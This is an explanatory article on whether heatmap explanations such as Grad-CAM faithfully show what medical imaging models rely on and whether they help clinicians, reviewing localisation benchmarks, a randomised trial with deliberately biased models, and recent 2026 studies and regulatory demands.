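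To compare a heatmap with an outline, a program first turned the heatmap into a shape by choosing a cut-off score for each abnormality and keeping everything above it. Another way of choosing the cut-off gave similar results. The researchers then measured intersection over union (IoU) and the hit rate. IoU, which Zhao and colleagues also used, is the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is the share of X-rays on which the heatmap's highest point lies inside the radiologists' outline. For comparison, the other three radiologists each marked the single most representative point.

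The two measures can give conflicting results. If a lesion covers 4 square centimetres and lies entirely within a highlighted patch of 20 square centimetres, the IoU is only 4/20 = 0.2, but the heatmap counts as a hit if its highest point is on the lesion. On one X-ray showing fluid around a lung, the IoU was 0.078, but the heatmap still counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the second group of radiologists. The percentages below come from their July 2022 preprint and are relative to the radiologists' scores. The average gap in IoU is slightly smaller in the journal version.

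| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over ten abnormalities | 26.6% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Significantly better | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |

The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The networks were excellent at detecting tubes, wires and other support devices (0.969, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the heatmap's highest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

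Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists' on consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Consolidation often has vague edges, so the two groups of radiologists may have drawn quite different outlines. A single expert's outline is therefore an uncertain standard for some diseases, and comparing a heatmap's overlap with that of other experts is more informative than reporting the overlap alone.

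These results probably overstate how accurate the heatmaps would be in practice. The figures above cover only X-rays where the model had correctly detected the abnormality (Saporta and colleagues report IoU for the full set of X-rays separately). Doctors would also see maps for false alarms, which have no lesion to mark. Saporta and colleagues also found that a single network located abnormalities less accurately than the group of 30, on all ten abnormalities by IoU and on six by hit rate. Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident. If the same holds in a hospital, the maps will be least accurate for the uncertain cases, where a doctor is most likely to want help.

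Locating a lesion in a three-dimensional scan is harder still, because the map has to mark the right slice as well as the right place on it. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet with attention maps from a transformer they designed. A radiologist judged 150 maps from each model, 50 for each type of scan, without knowing which model had produced each map.

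| Scan | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: lesion's core | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: lesion's core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Chest CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| **Total of 150** | **37** | **0** | **136** | **57** |

The ResNet diagnosed breast cancer and lung tumours almost as well as the transformer. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the ResNet scored 0.91 for breasts and 0.92 for lungs, and the transformer scored 0.94 and 0.95. A doctor who judged the ResNet by its maps would have thought it far worse than it was. On knees, it scored only 0.69 to the transformer's 0.85, so the poor knee maps may partly reflect a poor model.

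Müller-Franzes and colleagues conclude that the transformer is easier to explain. But the comparison changes both the model and the mapping method, so it can't show which made the difference. Resolution may also have contributed. Later layers of a three-dimensional ResNet usually shrink the scan in depth as well as in width and height, so one Grad-CAM cell can span several slices. This transformer computes a separate attention weight for every slice. Even so, its maps missed the lesion's core in 93 of 150 cases. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on one radiologist's subjective judgements and did not measure overlap.

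### What an expert's outline cannot test

A faithful heatmap shows what the model used, which may lie outside the area that an expert outlines as diseased. Suppose one model detects collapsed lungs from the lung itself, and another detects them from the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Suppose also that one heatmap method is faithful and another highlights the collapsed lung regardless of what the model used.

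| | Model that uses the lung | Model that uses the tube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful method | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Method that always highlights the lung | High overlap | High overlap |

Averaged over both models, the unfaithful method scores better on overlap. It would also hide the second model's fault, which is the kind of fault doctors hope heatmaps will reveal. A hospital that gives more weight to overlap is therefore more likely to choose a method that can't reveal a bad model.

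Low overlap is also ambiguous, because the model may have used the wrong region, the method may have put the colour in the wrong place, or the coloured patch may be too coarse for a small lesion. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method is responsible for poor results. A doctor who blames the model could reject a sound one, as might have happened with the CT scans where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart instead of the lungs.

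Overlap with the lesion's outline is a reasonable test of a heatmap when there is separate evidence that the model uses the lesion, for example if digitally removing lesions from scans changes its answers. Without that evidence, one could argue that most models have to use the lesion because often nothing else in the image predicts the disease, but this assumes what the heatmap was supposed to show. Even a model that uses no spurious cues may rely on legitimate signs outside the outline, such as a windpipe that a collapsed lung has pushed aside.

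Benchmarks against experts' outlines test a narrower question, whether a doctor can use the heatmap to locate disease. The X-ray benchmark clearly shows that doctors can't rely on heatmaps to locate small lung lesions. A doctor who searches only the highlighted area may miss a lesion next to it. The benchmarks can also fairly compare how well different heatmap methods locate disease, provided the model stays the same.

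### Do heatmaps help doctors diagnose?

A heatmap could improve diagnoses even if it doesn't accurately show how the model made its prediction, so only studies of doctors can show whether it is useful in practice. Some studies might compare doctors working alone with doctors who have both a prediction and a heatmap, but this measures the combined effect of the two. To find out what the heatmap adds, researchers also need to test doctors who see only the prediction.

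*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, that gain amounts to about 7 more correct answers out of 875.

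The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points of improvement. Without the middle condition, the researchers might have credited the heatmap with the whole rise. The surgeons also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time with each scan.

Only 8 of the studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, and some of those measured opinions of the explanations, not their effect on diagnostic accuracy. In one, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for trust and ease of understanding. In another, 118 people without medical expertise saw LIME maps, LRP maps or counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change to alter the model's answer. The counterfactual images did significantly better than the maps on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

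### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model's mistakes, in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was the cause.

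Participants first diagnosed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in patients over 80.

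Without help, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With a biased model, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only its predictions, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, since a 7-point improvement would have undone more than half the harm the model did to accuracy. But the best estimate is that heatmaps undid about a fifth of that harm, and participants who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been without any model.

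Heatmaps look somewhat better when good and bad models are considered together. On these estimates, predictions alone would make clinicians less accurate overall if more than about 20% of the predictions came from a biased model. With heatmaps, that threshold would rise to about 33%. The estimates are too imprecise to show that this advantage is real, and a hospital that knew a third of its predictions were biased would do better to fix or remove the model.

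These heatmaps highlighted the irrelevant features but still did not help clinicians enough to catch the model's error. To catch it, a clinician had to notice colour on the bones, realise that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia. As Jabbour told Malcom and Smith, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. Medical training alone did not make this easy enough. However, the trial used written cases, and clinicians who worked with one model for months might learn to recognise its faults.

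### From 96.7% to 99.9%

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) reported a much more favourable result in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists looked for cancer in 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. With the heatmaps, they took about 25% less time and their average accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which is a drop from about 30 mistakes each to about one.

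The order of the readings is a serious problem because each radiologist had already studied an image before seeing it with the heatmap. People often correct mistakes when they look again, and they are usually faster with a familiar image. The paper describes neither a waiting period to let the radiologists forget the images nor a group who read them again without heatmaps. Either would have helped to separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of repetition.

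The study also didn't test how the radiologists performed when they saw only the model's prediction. Nady and colleagues report that the model was 99.5% accurate on a test set of 912 images (their counts of correct and incorrect answers imply 99.2%). A heatmap can reveal the prediction, for instance if images that the model classes as normal produce pale or scattered maps. A radiologist who inferred the predictions from the heatmaps and copied them would have scored over 99%. The radiologists seem to have made fewer mistakes than the model, so they did more than copy it, but the study can't show whether the heatmaps helped them do so.

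The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The model's test set contained 38 images from each of 24 patients. If the radiologists read those images, they saw each patient's lungs many times, and recognising a tumour in one image would have helped them recognise it in the next. Results from so few patients can easily change with another sample.

The heatmaps may still have been useful despite these problems. A highlighted patch may well draw a tired radiologist's eye to a tumour they would have missed. But the contrast with Jabbour's trial is not surprising, because doctors have almost no chance to be misled by a model that is nearly always right. A better test would randomly assign images to three conditions (no help, prediction only, prediction with heatmap), leave weeks between readings of the same image, and include enough of the model's mistakes to measure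 overreliance.

Nady and colleagues also used the maps to argue that the model relies on the same signs as radiologists rather than on irrelevant artefacts. The average IoU with the radiologists' outlines was 0.72, and the highest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases. These results are good evidence that the maps can help locate lesions in these images. They don't show that the model used the spiky borders or uneven texture that the researchers mention, because the highlighted patch covers those features along with the rest of the tumour.

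### How medical papers use heatmaps in 2026

Concern about the gap between what a heatmap shows and what researchers conclude from it dates back to at least 2022, when *Developing and Validating Multi-Modal Models for Mortality Prediction in COVID-19 Patients* criticised Grad-CAM analyses as often qualitative, made for publication, and not rigorous enough for most clinical uses. Several recent papers include clear warnings, but some still treat plausible maps as a check on the model.

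Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) state in the abstract of *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* that they did not interpret Grad-CAM maps as causal explanations. Later in the paper, they write that the maps allow them "to verify that the model is looking at biologically relevant features" instead of artefacts. That verification needs the kind of causal evidence that, according to the abstract, the maps don't provide.

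The same researchers also provide a measure of uncertainty. For each cell, their program can list several possible types, and the lists are designed to include the correct one a chosen proportion of the time. With a target of 95%, the lists included the correct type in 94.2% of cases in their own test set, which they report as slightly short of the target. The lists don't explain the model's answers, but a laboratory can use them to decide which cells a person should examine, and anyone with labelled images can test whether they include the correct type as often as intended.

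In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model and rated their clinical plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. They found that 95% of the maps at least partly matched the expected area, and saw signs that artefacts had influenced 9%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 4 maps must have both matched the expected area at least partly and shown signs of influence from artefacts. A partial match therefore does not show that a model has ignored artefacts.

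All 100 maps came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review can't show whether maps for misclassified images would have looked less plausible. A doctor would need that difference to catch the model's mistakes. The paper warns readers to treat Grad-CAM as coarse localisation and not as a definitive marking of disease.

Other papers state the limits of their own maps. *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* (2026), which grades arthritis in knee X-rays, cautions that Grad-CAM and attention maps alone do not establish clinical correctness. Two radiologists reviewed 150 of its test images, 30 from each grade of severity, which at least avoids showing only the clearest cases. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* (2026) warns against reading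 highlighted areas in tissue images as the exact boundaries of a tumour. But its proposed validation would measure how far the maps overlap with pathologists' outlines, which would test whether they locate the tumour but not whether they show what the model relied on.

Reviews can spread the same confusion to a wider audience. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (2026) cites an average IoU of 0.71 between Grad-CAM maps and experts' outlines on heart MRI scans, and 0.68 on ultrasound images. It describes the maps as explanations that a cardiologist can validate using standard diagnostic criteria. A cardiologist can confirm that the highlighted muscle is diseased, but it would take a test of the model to show that the disease led the model to its answer.

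### What regulators and checklists ask for

Regulators have encouraged developers to provide explanations. According to Malcom and Smith, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called for the logic of medical AI models to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind an output. Borra and colleagues write that the FDA's action plan for medical software that uses machine learning and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation both emphasise transparency, documentation and human oversight. It is less clear whether the European regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Saporta and colleagues say only that some have argued it does.

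A heatmap is not enough for clinicians to review a model's reasoning, because it doesn't show which property of the highlighted area mattered or how the model used it. Jabbour's trial tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors and did not find a significant benefit. A developer could meet a general demand for transparency more usefully by documenting the training data and reporting how often the model fails for different groups of patients.

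*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (2025) recommends examining the features that contributed most to an output separately for correct detections, correct all-clears, false alarms and missed cases. If the same features dominate in all four groups, the explanation can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The review of 100 maps in *PulmoX-Net* covered only correct answers, so this comparison was not possible.

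The checklist also suggests looking for bias across many cases at once. Disproportionate importance for a feature such as age, race or gender may be a warning sign, and developers can combine this with standard fairness measures, which compare a model's results between groups. For Jabbour's pneumonia model, such a comparison would probably have revealed more than any heatmap. A table of false alarms among patients under and over 80 would have shown the bias without requiring a doctor to recognise it from the heatmap's colour over a bone.
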